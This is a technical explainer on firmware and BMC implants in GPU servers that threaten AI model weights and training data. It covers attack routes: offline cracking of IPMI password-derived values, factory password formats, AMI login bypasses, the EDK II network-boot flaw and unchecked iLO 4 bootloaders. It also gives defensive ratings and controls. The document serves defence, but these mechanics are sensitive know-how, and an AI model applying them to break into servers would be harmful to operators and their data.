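# Firmware and BMC implants on GPU servers: the threat to AI model weights and training data, and how to detect it

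## The firmware in a GPU server and where weights and data lie

Firmware is software stored in a chip on a device or circuit board. It runs the device before and beneath the operating system. Many parts of an AI server have their own firmware, including the main processors, the graphics processors (GPUs) that do most of the arithmetic, network cards, drives, switches and power supplies. So does the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer that lets administrators control the server remotely, even when the rest of it is off. Malicious code that an attacker puts into one of these parts is called an implant. It can survive a reinstallation of the operating system, and security tools that run in that operating system will mostly fail to detect it.

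The main target in such a server is the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that hold the model's abilities. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) explains that producing the weights of a leading model takes vast computing power, data and skill, while running a stolen copy takes only modest hardware and knowledge of the model's architecture. Training data varies more in its value to an attacker. Much of it comes from public sources or commercial resellers, as RAND noted, but customers' records and private collections do not. An attacker may also want to alter the data as well as copy it.

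### The computers inside one server

NVIDIA's DGX B300, an eight-GPU server, is a good example because NVIDIA publishes its parts list and firmware versions. It has two Intel Xeon processors and 2 to 4 terabytes of memory, which make up the host together with the operating system. The eight GPUs have 288 gigabytes of memory each. Eight ConnectX-8 network cards link the GPUs to other servers. Two BlueField-3 cards connect the server to storage and to the management network. These are data processing units (DPUs), which are network cards with their own processor cores and operating system. Eight drives cache data, and two more hold the host's operating system.

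NVIDIA's *DGX B300 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.1* lists 21 kinds of firmware for the July 2026 release, 15 under the motherboard tray and 6 under the GPU tray. Many exist in several copies because the server has twelve power supplies and eight GPUs. An example inventory in NVIDIA's *Redfish APIs Support* has 66 entries. The table covers the parts that handle weights and data, or that control the parts that do.

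| Component | Where its firmware lies | What powers it | Does reinstalling the host's operating system rewrite it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host processors | Flash chip in the motherboard tray | Main power | No |
| BMC | Its own flash chip | Standby power, whenever the mains is connected | No |
| GPU board's management controller (HMC) | Flash on the GPU board | Probably main power | No |
| GPUs | Flash beside each GPU | Main power | No, except for a portion that the driver loads from disk at each start |
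| ConnectX-8 network cards | Flash on each card | Main power; a card that shares its port with a BMC also needs standby power | No |
| BlueField-3 DPUs | Flash on the card, plus storage for the card's own operating system | Main power, sometimes standby power as well | No; the card's operating system needs its own reinstallation |
| Drive controllers | Memory inside each drive | Main power | No |

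Flash is the rewritable memory chip that holds firmware. It keeps its contents without power and is separate from the server's disks, which is why the entries in the last column vary so little. In *Lights Out*, a 2026 survey of BMCs, the security researcher HD Moore explains that reinstalling the host's operating system writes only to the host's disk, while the BMC's firmware, settings and user accounts are stored elsewhere. Replacing the disk also leaves the firmware on other parts in place. NVIDIA's *DGX B300 Service Manual* has separate procedures for replacing the boot drives, the data drives, the BlueField cards and the module that carries the BMC.

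However, the host's operating system can rewrite firmware. For the older DGX H100 and H200, NVIDIA's *About Firmware Updates* describes two ways to update firmware, through the BMC or with commands from the host. Some driver packages also start a firmware updater during installation, so a freshly rebuilt server may end up with newer firmware on its network cards. This side effect is not a reliable way to remove an implant.

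Switching the host off and on does not restart the BMC, which starts when the server is plugged in and, according to Moore, stops only when the server loses mains power. A DGX B300 with fewer than three working power supplies will not boot, but NVIDIA notes that its BMC remains available. On the H100 and H200, an administrator must cut mains power to every power supply before new firmware takes effect on the root-of-trust chips, which check other firmware, and on the boards' programmable logic.

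There is less evidence about the GPU board. Dell's *PowerEdge* support note reports that the board of eight H100 GPUs disappears from the BMC's inventory, by design, while the server is off. This suggests that the GPU board and its controller run on main power, but it does not prove that the B300 works the same way.

A GPU server can have more than one BMC. Lenovo's *compute tray firmware* instructions have administrators query the GPU board's controller through the host's BMC, under a name that marks it as another BMC. BlueField cards also have a BMC, and NVIDIA (2026) maintains a separate manual for its IPMI and Redfish functions. So a server of this type may contain four management controllers (one for the host, one for the GPU board and one on each of the two DPUs), and an investigator who checks only the host's BMC would leave the other three unexamined.

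The map carries over reasonably well to neighbouring generations. NVIDIA's *DGX H100/H200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.2* has nearly the same entries, with drives from Samsung, Micron and Kioxia. NVIDIA's *Key Components of DGX SuperPOD* shows that the newer DGX Rubin NVL8 keeps the eight-GPU layout. In the B300, however, the ConnectX-8 cards sit in the GPU tray and connect directly to the GPUs, which matters for security because it puts a network card's firmware one link away from GPU memory.

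### Starting up, remote control and memory access

When an administrator switches the host on, its processors first run UEFI, the firmware that sets up memory and devices, finds a boot drive and starts the small program there that loads the operating system. (NVIDIA's lists use the older name, BIOS.) With Secure Boot on, UEFI runs that program only if its digital signature passes a check. Secure Boot protects the steps after UEFI, but it does not check UEFI itself or the BMC, which has been running since the server was plugged in.

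Administrators control a BMC through two standard interfaces, the older IPMI and the newer Redfish, which works over ordinary web connections. NVIDIA's *Using the Baseboard Management Controller (BMC)* describes the everyday uses: reading temperatures and fan speeds, switching power, viewing the server's screen and typing on its keyboard remotely, and attaching a remote disk image. Through Redfish, an administrator can also change UEFI settings and the boot order. On the B300, Redfish requests can come from the host as well as the management network, because an internal network link connects the host to the BMC.

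The BMC also installs other components' firmware. NVIDIA's *Firmware Update Steps* describes a procedure in which the BMC updates the host's UEFI, the root-of-trust chips, the switches that connect internal devices, the power supplies and the programmable logic. This makes a large fleet easier to run, but it complicates recovery from a break-in, because the BMC used to reinstall the other firmware may itself be compromised.

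NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports 18 vulnerabilities in BMC firmware from American Megatrends, which supplies much of the industry. After taking over the BMC, NVIDIA's security researchers used one of its functions to read and write the host's UEFI flash directly. They confirmed by experiment that they could turn off Secure Boot by changing settings stored there.

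Devices can also reach data through direct memory access (DMA), which lets them read or write the host's memory without going through the processor. GPU servers rely on DMA because drives, network cards and GPUs could not exchange data at full speed if the processor had to copy every byte. To prevent abuse, hardware called the IOMMU restricts which parts of host memory each device may reach. This protection depends on tables that the operating system fills in, and a device given broad permissions there can still reach much of the host's memory.

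Some BMCs have also had such access. Moore lists a 16-megabyte window through which HPE's iLO4 controller could read and write host memory, invisibly to the host's operating system, and cites similar work on Dell's iDRAC. Both findings date from 2019. They show that shipping servers have had this design, but not what the B300's BMC can reach.

Other connections are much narrower. Cloudflare's *How we used OpenBMC to support AI inference on GPUs* (2023) describes a slow management bus that connects the company's BMCs to the slot holding the GPU. Cloudflare used it to read the GPU's temperature sensor and a small chip that stores inventory data. Such a connection between two chips does not mean that one can read the other's main memory.

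### Vulnerabilities, implants and ordinary malware

A vulnerability is a flaw that would let someone do what they should not be able to do. The 18 flaws that NVIDIA's researchers found were vulnerabilities, and they existed in every server with that firmware, whether or not anyone had attacked it. An implant is malicious code that an attacker has put in a device's firmware or in the configuration stored beside it.

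Firmware vulnerabilities and implants need different remedies. A firmware update fixes a vulnerability, but an implant installed earlier may remain, particularly if the compromised controller performs the update. An attacker who had an administrator's password or handled the board before delivery can also install an implant without an unpatched flaw. Evidence that a server is fully patched is therefore weak evidence that it is free of implants, and vice versa.

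Ordinary malware runs in the operating system and is stored on its disk, so security software may detect it and wiping the disk removes it. Malware with full control of the host can, however, be used to write an implant into firmware. An attacker may also leave behind something that is not code, such as an extra account on the BMC. Like an implant, the account survives reinstallation because it is stored outside the operating system's disk, but comparing the firmware with the vendor's original will not reveal it.

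### Weights and training data through a working day

During a training run, data travels from separate storage servers to the GPU server through its BlueField DPUs. For nodes with the same GPUs, NVIDIA's *Appendix* on node configurations assigns storage and in-band management traffic to these cards and traffic between GPUs to the ConnectX-8s. If the storage servers and the host encrypt the traffic between them, a DPU handles only ciphertext. Operators can also move encryption and decryption onto the DPU to spare the main processors, in which case its firmware handles unencrypted data.

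Some of the data stays on the eight cache drives, which hold about 31 terabytes together. These drives are self-encrypting, which protects the data if a thief removes one but not if the drive's firmware is malicious, because the drive's own controller does the encrypting and returns plain data on every read once the host has unlocked it. The two boot drives have weaker protection. NVIDIA describes them as "software encryptable", so someone has to turn encryption on. The boot drives were unencrypted on the machine that NVIDIA's researchers broke into through its BMC.

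The data then moves to host memory, where the processors unpack it and arrange it into batches. The data and any weights that pass through are normally unencrypted there. Every device with DMA permission can access this memory directly, including the GPUs, the network cards, the drive controllers and, on some designs, the BMC. UEFI has no hardware connection of its own to this memory, but it runs on the processors before the operating system starts and sets up the environment in which all later software runs.

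The batches then move into GPU memory, where the weights are. The eight GPUs together have 2.3 terabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters takes up one terabyte at one byte per parameter, so a single inference server can hold all of it. Training the same model by a common method takes about 16 bytes per parameter, including gradients and optimiser state. That comes to 16 terabytes, which requires at least seven such servers. Each training server holds only part of the model at any moment, but in some widely used schemes the servers continually exchange weights, so every weight passes through every server during each training step.

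GPU memory is also unencrypted by default. The GPU's firmware, the NVSwitch chips that join the eight GPUs, and the ConnectX-8 cards are closest to it. The GPU board also has a management controller, mainly to monitor and update these parts. Its location on the board does not by itself show that it can read the weights.

Throughout the run, the servers exchange gradients and pieces of the model over the ConnectX-8 cards, whose combined rate of 6.4 terabits a second is enough to carry a terabyte in a little over a second. This traffic is generally unencrypted within the cluster and is hard to monitor. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) says that such volumes of internal traffic make conventional inspection and network segmentation less useful, and that the specialised networks between AI processors lack the checkpoints that ordinary security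 standards rely on.

The training run periodically saves a checkpoint, a file from which training can resume after a failure. The Foundation for American Innovation calls it "a portable copy of the model". The pieces of the model leave GPU memory, usually pass through host memory, and go to storage through the DPUs, perhaps with a stop on the local drives. Because a checkpoint gathers in one place what training had spread over many machines, this may be the best time to steal the model. Saving it depends on the same DPU and drive firmware as the data loaded earlier.

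When the host shuts down, its memory and the GPUs' memory lose their contents, but the drives and every flash chip keep theirs, and the BMC stays on.

Confidential computing, a set of processor and GPU features that hide data in use from the rest of the machine, can close some of these gaps. RAND's experts strongly favoured it, though in mid-2024 RAND still judged it not ready for production. Without it, encryption protects the weights in transit and in storage at most, and they are unencrypted wherever a chip computes with them.

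### The attackers, and RAND's two scales

How much this matters depends on who is attacking. Much of the discussion still uses terms from RAND's 2024 report, which sorts attacking operations into five operational capacities (OC1 to OC5) and defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by which of these a system can likely thwart. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints both sets of definitions unchanged, but relabels the security levels for weights WSL1 to WSL5 to distinguish them from a parallel scale for protecting research know-how.

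| Capacity | Rough size of one operation | Typical actors | Level that should thwart it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited skill, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyists, untargeted attacks | SL1 |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with fewer means but real access | Major criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
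| OC4 | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state infrastructure | Leading state-sponsored groups | SL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists, years, up to $1 billion, with methods years ahead of public knowledge | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | SL5 |

Criminals fall mostly at OC2 and OC3. They do attack BMCs, and Moore's chronology includes ransomware that used BMCs for access in 2018. But extortion is profitable without years of stealth, so criminals have less reason than spies to build a lasting implant.

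An insider counts as OC3, and RAND warns that SL2 leaves insiders out of its threat model. This is a serious omission for firmware, because a technician who administers BMCs or swaps failed boards already has the access that an outsider would need months to obtain.

Two other kinds of attacker have no OC level of their own because they are defined by their position. One is a previous tenant, a customer who rented the whole server before the present user and had full control of its operating system. Moore found that on BMCs running the open-source OpenBMC firmware, this control was enough to add BMC accounts and set passwords without a BMC login, unless the operator had turned on an optional filter. Such a tenant might be a lone hacker at OC2 or a front for an intelligence service.

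A supplier, meaning anyone who makes, ships, repairs or resells the parts, can act before the owner takes any measurements. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted judged that the hardware supply chain is much harder for OC1 and OC2 to compromise than software, since a hardware compromise takes physical access or a manufacturing relationship. Buyers have little leverage because only a few firms make AI hardware.

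States fall into OC4 and OC5, and for them a quiet, durable foothold is worth the expense. Public records don't reliably show how often they obtain one. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. There could therefore be many more firmware implants than the few publicly known, though the short public list is not evidence that there are.

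RAND's benchmarks address firmware starting at the lowest level, SL1, which calls for devices with a root of trust. SL3 adds careful hardware sourcing and frequent comparison with a known-good configuration, and SL4 adds source-code audits of the hardware and confidential computing. SL5, which RAND said in 2024 nobody could yet achieve, adds formal verification of key hardware and strict limits on who may supply it.

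RAND designed the levels only for the theft of weights and left out training data and sabotage, so using them to assess an implant that poisons a dataset or alters a model goes beyond their intended scope. The experts also agreed far less about the upper levels than the lower ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would suffice against anyone, and others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

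## How attackers reach the firmware, and how to judge a fleet's exposure

Attackers can reach a GPU server's firmware by five main routes: the management network, the host's operating system, another component inside the chassis, a network boot, and the supply chain. The routes differ mostly in what the attacker must already have. *The Unbearable Lightness of BMC*, a 2018 paper by the security researchers Waisman and Soler, excludes physical access and considers three scenarios: management network to BMC, host to BMC, and BMC to host. Because an attacker can move from the BMC to the host, a break-in at the BMC rarely stays confined to it.

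### The management network

To attack a BMC over the network, an attacker must be able to send it packets and must have either a valid login or a flaw that bypasses the login. Most operators intend to keep BMCs on a separate network, but many boards let the BMC share the host's network port. Moore points out that the access rules on a shared port were probably written for the server without considering the BMC. On hardware from several manufacturers, a single IPMI command can move the BMC from its own port to the shared one, so the cabling diagram may not show which port the BMC is using.

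IPMI makes the next step easier. Version 2.0, whose login protocol dates from 2004, logs a user in through an exchange of four messages. The client sends a username and a random number. The BMC replies with a random number of its own and an HMAC, a hash that depends on a secret key. The key here is the account's password:

value = HMAC(password; session numbers, both random numbers, BMC identifier, requested role, username)

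A legitimate client uses this value to confirm that the BMC knows the password. The client doesn't have to prove that it knows the password until the third message, so an attacker stops after the second. The attacker knows every input to the hash except the password, so they can compute it for candidate passwords on their own hardware until one matches. Help Net Security's *Exposed BMCs hand out password hashes before login* (2026) explains that one reply is enough to test every candidate, and that an alarm based on repeated failed logins will not go off because there are none.

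The security researcher Dan Farmer published this flaw, CVE-2013-4786, in 2013. Vendors cannot patch it without breaking compatibility with standard clients, because the IPMI 2.0 specification requires the BMC to send the value in its reply. Limiting the number of requests would not help much, since the attacker needs only one. Moore notes that the BMC must also store passwords in a recoverable form, not as one-way hashes, because it needs the original password to compute the HMAC. Anyone who later reads the BMC's flash can recover the passwords.

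Farmer's other findings from 2013 are easier to fix. They include a mode that turns authentication off and a login with an empty username, and operators can disable both. The complete remedy for the password-derived value is to disable IPMI over the network and use Redfish instead. Where that isn't possible, a long random password makes the value useless in practice, but it doesn't fix the protocol's other flaws.

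### Two measurements from 2026

On 6 May 2026, researchers at the security company Lava used Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, to find 36,872 public addresses that responded to IPMI. Of these, 24,650 (67%) returned a password-derived value before login. The researchers compared these values with lists of likely passwords. At 2,340 addresses, a named account had a password from a public wordlist, and at 6,240, an empty username had a weak password.

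These are counts of addresses, and btw.media warns against reading them as counts of servers or data centres. Several machines can share one address, and an address can be reassigned after the scan. A matched password also does not mean that anyone logged in with it, and Lava did not look for break-ins.

Lava's most relevant test for AI covered only two neighbouring addresses at a US provider of bare-metal GPU servers, which are whole machines rented without a virtualisation layer. The provider's published policy permits such tests. Both machines had current Supermicro boards and still had the factory password. The researchers did not log in. They reported the problem the same day, and the provider closed the exposure. Two machines are too few to estimate how common this is, but they show that a GPU provider can put recent hardware on the public internet with its factory password unchanged.

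Making that password unique to each machine was not enough. Supermicro's, printed on a chassis sticker, is always ten capital letters, which gives 26^10, or about 141 trillion, possibilities. Eight GPUs could try them all in an estimated one hour, according to Help Net Security. HPE's factory passwords are shorter, and in Lava's laboratory eight workstation GPUs needed 32 seconds for each captured value. Such an attack is well within the $1,000 budget of OC1, the weakest attacker on RAND's scale. At about 39 billion guesses a second, the speed implied by the Supermicro estimate, a random 16-character password of letters and digits would take tens of billions of years to guess.

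After Lava notified Supermicro in June, the company accepted that the attack was plausible, repeated its advice to change default passwords, and said it would consider longer default passwords for future hardware.

Moore's study, presented at the Black Hat conference in August 2026, is larger and also covers corporate networks. His team searched Shodan for 79 classes of device, then ran its own scanner against the addresses it found. The team also ran the same tests on an anonymised sample of devices from corporate inventories. His counts of "out-of-band devices" include BMCs and other remote administration equipment, such as serial console servers.

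| Moore's measure | Public internet | Internal sample |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-band devices | 125,430 | 130,448 |
| BMCs | 82,455 | 130,430 |
| Devices that answer IPMI | 50,945 | 72,996 |
| Devices that return a password-derived value before login | 23,288 | 61,817 |
| Devices at critical risk | 28,532 | 37,493 |

In the internal sample, 47% of devices returned the password-derived value, against 19% on the internet. Part of this gap arises because Moore's internet total includes decoys, which researchers and security companies set up to attract attackers. Decoys make up a little over a fifth of that total, and the internal sample has none. Without them, the share of devices at critical risk no longer differs between the groups, at about 29% in each. The share returning password-derived values still differs, at roughly 24% on the internet and 47% in the internal sample.

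Moore also points to survivor bias. A BMC that is easy to break into probably does not last long on the public internet before an attacker or its owner deals with it, while the same BMC on an internal network can go unnoticed for years. This seems a plausible explanation for much of the remaining difference, although his data do not test it. Either way, the results don't support the idea that controllers behind a firewall are better configured. Neither sample was of GPU servers, so the percentages are a poor guide to the rate in any particular AI cluster.

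The two studies found similar numbers of public devices that return the value, 24,650 for Lava and 23,288 for Moore. Their percentages differ because Moore found more devices that answer IPMI at all. Moore cites a 2013 university census that found about 100,000 exposed controllers. Exposure has probably fallen since then, though the methods are too different to say by how much.

Moore's team also found new flaws, which matter more than the old one. Using only previously known flaws, an attacker without credentials could trivially exploit 2% of the internet devices and 8% of the internal ones. The new flaws raise those figures to 23% and 29%. In several products, the BMC negotiated encryption and integrity checks at the start of a session, then accepted commands that had neither. In others, a client could skip part of the login exchange. Four chains of such flaws, across three vendors' software,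 gave an attacker administrator rights without a password.

runZero's *Lights Out BMC Research*, from Moore's company, lists the affected products. They include OpenBMC, AMI's MegaRAC, and the controllers of Supermicro, HPE, Dell, H3C and Fujitsu. In September 2026 Moore's company disclosed the login bypass and privilege flaws in OpenBMC. These matter for AI clusters in particular, because Moore names NVIDIA, Supermicro and the largest cloud companies among those that build on OpenBMC. A strong password does not stop a login bypass. That is one reason why switching IPMI off comes first in his list of controls.

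### AMI's firmware, from the login page to the host

NVIDIA's 2023 study of AMI firmware shows how far an attacker can get after reaching a BMC. The researchers had no source code and worked from a firmware image they took from a device. They found the 18 flaws already mentioned and wrote working exploits for nine.

Attackers can combine several of these flaws. The 2013 attack on IPMI needs a valid username, and the firmware leaked usernames through timing. It compared a submitted name with the stored one character by character and stopped at the first difference, so a slightly slower reply meant that more of the name was right. Once they had the username, the researchers could guess the password offline. The leak also weakens Moore's recommendation to give every device a unique username, at least on firmware that still has the timing flaw.

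Attackers could exploit a more serious flaw without logging in. The code that handled login attempts copied input into a fixed amount of memory without checking the input's length, and the researchers used this to run their own code on the BMC. They said the exploit was not difficult because the firmware lacked protections that have been standard on ordinary computers for years, such as placing programs at unpredictable memory addresses. Other flaws, reachable after login, exposed the whole user database, which stored encrypted passwords alongside their keys.

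From the BMC, the team used the remote keyboard and screen to change the host operating system's boot settings and get a command prompt on the host without any user's password. Secure Boot was off on that machine. If it had been on, an attacker would first have had to turn it off in the UEFI settings, which a UEFI password can prevent, or use the direct path to the UEFI flash that the team also tested. NVIDIA confirmed the whole sequence on real equipment, so it is good evidence that an attacker who controls a BMC can take control of the host, though only for the firmware and configuration the team examined. AMI has patched the flaws.

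Attackers have used a later AMI flaw, CVE-2024-54085. Eclypsium, a firmware-security company, found it in MegaRAC after two earlier rounds of flaws in the same software, and describes it in *Remotely Exploitable AMI Vulnerabilities Introduce Risk In Cloud Infrastructure Supply Chain*. An attacker could forge a Redfish request so that the BMC treated it as coming from the trusted internal link to the host and skipped the login. Redfish is generally safer than the older IPMI protocol, but disabling IPMI would not have helped because the flaw did not involve it.

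The flaw became public in March 2025. On 25 June the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added it to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities, the first BMC flaw to appear there. The vulnerability database GCVE (2025) includes CISA's assessment that exploitation is active, that attackers can automate it and that the flaw's technical impact is total. There is no published account of who the victims were, how many there were, or whether anyone left an implant behind. The listing is a good reason to patch at once, but it can't be used to estimate how many servers attackers have entered this way.

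To close this route, operators need to restrict the management network to administrators, turn off IPMI, replace factory passwords before connecting a server, and install BMC updates. NVIDIA also advises monitoring the BMC for changes in firmware, configuration and login behaviour.

### Administrator rights on the host

Here the attacker already controls the server's operating system. They may have broken in through ordinary software or rented the machine. Even a perfectly isolated management network doesn't stop this attack, because the commands travel inside the chassis.

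On OpenBMC, this internal channel treats the host's administrator as an administrator of the BMC, as the case of the previous tenant showed. Other products do the same, including HPE's controllers, which have a host channel that logs the sender in automatically. Moore notes that HPE ships this as a feature. Administrators can legitimately use it to configure the BMC and update its firmware from the host without managing a second password.

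Some ASPEED BMC chips have a lower-level path through hardware bridges that let the host read and write the BMC's memory and reach its flash controller. Researchers disclosed this in January 2019, and Moore found that affected parts shipped for years afterwards. BMC firmware can switch the bridges off, but Moore warned in his companion DEF CON talk that someone can clear the protective settings later. He also added the newer AST2600 to the list of chips that ship with bridges enabled.

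The tools that operators use to prepare servers can also give users access to the BMC that they should not have. OpenStack's *OSSA-2026-025* (2026) describes a flaw in Ironic, a program that installs operating systems on bare-metal servers. Any user with permission to deploy a server could include a deployment step that sent arbitrary IPMI commands to the server's BMC. Ironic normally reserved one way of sending these commands for system administrators, but it left others open. Installing a fixed version of Ironic corrects the flaw.

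Moore ranks disabling the host's internal IPMI channel second among his six controls. He also suggests blocking the driver modules that use it. Blocking them helps against accidents and unsophisticated malware, but a tenant with administrator rights can probably undo anything configured in the operating system, so disabling the channel on the BMC matters more. Some bare-metal providers already do this, although it is less convenient because firmware updates then have to go through the management network.

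### Another component on the management bus

The BMC identifies the server's components by querying them over an internal bus that connects it to network cards, power supplies and the GPU board. Each component replies with a description of itself. To attack the BMC over this bus, an attacker must already control one of those components, such as a counterfeit, a second-hand part with altered firmware, or a network card compromised by other means.

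Moore's team found that the BMC accepted any of these parts on the bus without authenticating them. Each part's reply also included its own length, which some BMC software used without checking, so a malicious part could send a false length and overrun the BMC's memory. One of the flaws was in the firmware update code that runs before the BMC checks the update's signature.

A GPU server is more exposed to this route than an ordinary server because it has more parts. But the route is much harder for an attacker to enter, and Moore reports no attack that used it. For most operators it deserves less attention than a BMC with a factory password. Still, an attacker who compromises a network card may reach the BMC even when both the management network and the host channel are closed.

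None of Moore's six controls addresses this route. Operators depend on vendors to fix the BMC's code and to add authentication for parts, but they can buy from controlled sources and treat replacement parts with the same suspicion as new servers.

### Network boot

Data centres often start a server from the network instead of its own disk, especially when they install or reinstall many machines. UEFI contacts a boot server and loads an operating system from it. UEFI must therefore contain network software, which attackers can send data to before any operating system or security tool is running. Quarkslab, a security company, explains that network boot originally used a few simple protocols. The addition of IPv6 to the UEFI specification in 2010 brought in many more, and the code for each can contain vulnerabilities.

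On 22 October 2026, TianoCore disclosed CVE-2026-97631, a critical flaw in this code. TianoCore is the open-source project behind EDK II, on which most hardware makers base their UEFI. The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026) traces the flaw to an incorrect length calculation from April 2008, which meant that oversized error messages could overflow a fixed area of memory. An attacker needs no password but has to reach the machine during the short time it is booting from the network. The attacker can then always crash it, but running code is harder and requires knowing the exact firmware build.

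Google's researchers did this in their laboratory. Their code repaired the damaged memory so that the machine would keep running, then altered the firmware's signature checks. The machine then started an unsigned operating system with Secure Boot still enabled. Secure Boot could not prevent this because it does not check UEFI itself. The demonstration involved a single boot. To leave an implant, an attacker would still have to write to flash, which the published account does not cover.

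This flaw matters more to a GPU cloud that reinstalls servers between customers than to a company that installs each machine once. Every reinstallation over the network gives an attacker on the same network another chance to exploit the flaw, and an attacker can more easily find out which firmware build a server runs when it belongs to a large fleet of identical servers.

The source code has had a fix since 15 October, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Google and Anthropic AI models find 18-year-old EDK II flaw* (2026), but a server stays vulnerable until its maker issues new firmware and its operator installs it. HPE's first fixed versions are dated 11 to 13 November. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) warns that the fix could take months to reach deployed machines. In early December, ThreatRoundup's *Google and Anthropic AI Both Found the 18-Year-Old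 UEFI Boot Bug* (2026) reported no known attacks but three public repositories with exploit code.

Until the update arrives, an operator can turn off network boot on servers that do not need it and keep untrusted machines off the network that the other servers boot from. The second measure is worth keeping after the update, because the same EDK II package had nine other flaws in January 2024.

### The supply chain

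An attacker in the supply chain already has access to the server, its parts or the source of its firmware, so they don't need the other routes.

Some of this access takes little effort, because anyone who handles a chassis can read a factory password printed on its sticker. Moore's team also collected serial numbers and passwords from photographs of HPE labels in resale listings. It then found 694 HPE controllers at 84 organisations still using their factory passwords. Of these, 669 were iLO 4, 24 were older or unidentified, one was iLO 5 and none were iLO 6. The low counts for newer models don't show that they are safer, because Moore never ran a complete search of their password format, which mixes letters and digits. Lava's 32-second test suggests that such a search would be quick.

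Server makers that use the same firmware code can have the same flaws, even when no supplier is malicious. AMI sells BMC firmware to many server makers, so one flaw can appear under several brands, and each maker has to adapt the fix before its customers can install it. Many vendors' UEFI firmware is similarly built on EDK II. Buyers who compare server brands may therefore be choosing between versions of the same code. The EDK II package that contained the network-boot flaw had been without a designated maintainer since mid-2023, according to The Hacker News, and in February 2026 TianoCore ranked it as its most urgent unmaintained package.

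No setting closes this route completely. Changing every factory credential before first use makes the one on the sticker useless. NVIDIA advises customers to ask vendors how they build, test and maintain BMC firmware. It is also useful to ask how long the last few critical fixes took to get from the code's supplier to the customer. To detect implants installed before delivery, an operator needs technical checks on arrival and expected values from a source other than the machine being checked.

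### What AI contributed in 2026

AI models found the EDK II flaw twice. Google's firmware security team found it in May with a review system based on its Gemini models. The system compared candidate flaws, removed duplicates and tested whether an attacker could reach the faulty code, all before an engineer looked at the results. The team then built its demonstration of the Secure Boot bypass.

In early September, an unreleased research model at Anthropic independently found the same flaw. It had only the source code, without crash reports or testing tools to help locate the flaw. As The Hacker News reports, the model also wrote a fix, tests, versions of the fix for older releases, and rules for detecting attacks. Anthropic's researchers verified these before sending the fix to the maintainers.

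Human reviewers missed the flaw for 18 years, and then two companies found it within about four months. It was still secret and unpatched when the second company found it. An attacker with a comparable model could have found it that same summer, so it is risky to rely on a quiet period between discovery and disclosure.

Moore's team gathered 282 firmware versions from 40 vendors and looked for flaws without source code. Language models helped to unpack the firmware, turn the machine code into readable code and search it. In about a month, the work used 206 sessions and 38 billion tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes) and produced 123 confirmed findings, 23 of them critical or high in severity. Half of the tokens were used to measure exposure across networks and only 6% to develop exploits.

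Checking the models' output took people the most work. Moore says most leads were wrong, so the team tried to refute each one, ran what it could in emulation and tested some on physical servers. In one experiment, it gave eight models the same piece of HPE firmware and tracked twelve entries. All eight models reported the same six, but two entries appeared in only one model's results. Some models also described a safety check that did not exist. Agreement between models is therefore a good way to filter out false alarms, but a team that kept only what the models agreed on would miss real flaws.

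Firmware flaws will probably come to light faster than server makers are used to fixing them. The EDK II fix was publicly disclosed about a week after it entered the source code, and it took at least three more weeks to reach a server maker's download page. Operators who update firmware only once a year will be too slow to keep up.

### Rating a fleet

An operator can get a useful first rating from records and a few network tests, without opening any servers.

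1. List every management controller, including those on GPU boards and DPUs, with its firmware version and network port. Start from the physical inventory, because a scan shows only the controllers that answer it.
2. Test which controllers answer from the internet, from the office network, from an ordinary host and from another BMC. Shadowserver, which tracks exposed systems, publishes a report of hosts whose IPMI service is open to the internet. Moore's open-source scanner, OOBscan, covers internal networks.
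3. Check whether IPMI is on, whether any factory or shared passwords remain, and whether the BMC shares a port with the host.
4. Find out who has administrator rights on each host, and whether the BMC accepts commands from it without a login. Include customers and anyone who can deploy servers.
5. Compare firmware versions with the server maker's own notices for CVE-2024-54085, the 2026 IPMI flaws and the EDK II flaw. Note which servers boot from the network and what else is on that network.
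6. Give each server the highest rating in the table for which it meets any condition.

| Rating | Condition |
|---|---|
| Critical | A BMC answers from the internet, or an untrusted user has administrator rights on a host whose BMC accepts its commands without a login |
| High | A BMC answers from a general office or production network, has a factory password, or lacks the fix for a known login bypass; or the server boots with unpatched EDK II on a network that untrusted machines can reach |
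| Moderate | Only administrators can reach the BMC, but IPMI is on, BMCs can reach one another, or other security updates are missing |
| Lower | None of these conditions applies; the management-bus and supply-chain routes remain |

The thresholds are a matter of judgement, and an operator that holds valuable weights may want to treat "moderate" as unacceptable. The rating should also reflect the server's worst exposure since its last reliable check for implants. If a BMC was on the public internet in May and went behind a firewall in June, the server still needs an inspection.

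## How BMC and boot-firmware implants survive reinstallation

Malicious code that exists only in a BMC's memory can survive a reinstallation of the host because the BMC keeps running throughout. The code disappears only when the BMC itself restarts. To stay for months or years, an attacker has to leave something in storage that the machine will run again on its own.

### Three ways to persist

The most direct method is to replace the firmware in the BMC's flash memory, because reinstalling the host operating system or replacing the disk doesn't change it. In *Subverting your server through its BMC*, Périgaud, Gazet and Czarny (2018) studied how well iLO 4, the BMC in HPE's Gen8 and Gen9 servers, resists this attack. When iLO 4 started, the bootloader checked the signature of the BMC's operating system kernel, and the kernel then checked the programs that run on top of it. Nothing checked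 the bootloader itself, so an attacker who could write to the flash could install one that skipped the signature check, and the BMC would then load any software they had altered.

HPE servers with iLO 4 had a physical switch meant to protect the bootloader, but only the BMC's software enforced it. The software checked the switch's position before writing to the flash chip, so an attacker who controlled the software could skip the check. iLO 4 also lacked a hardware root of trust, which would have closed this gap by checking the bootloader from outside the flash.

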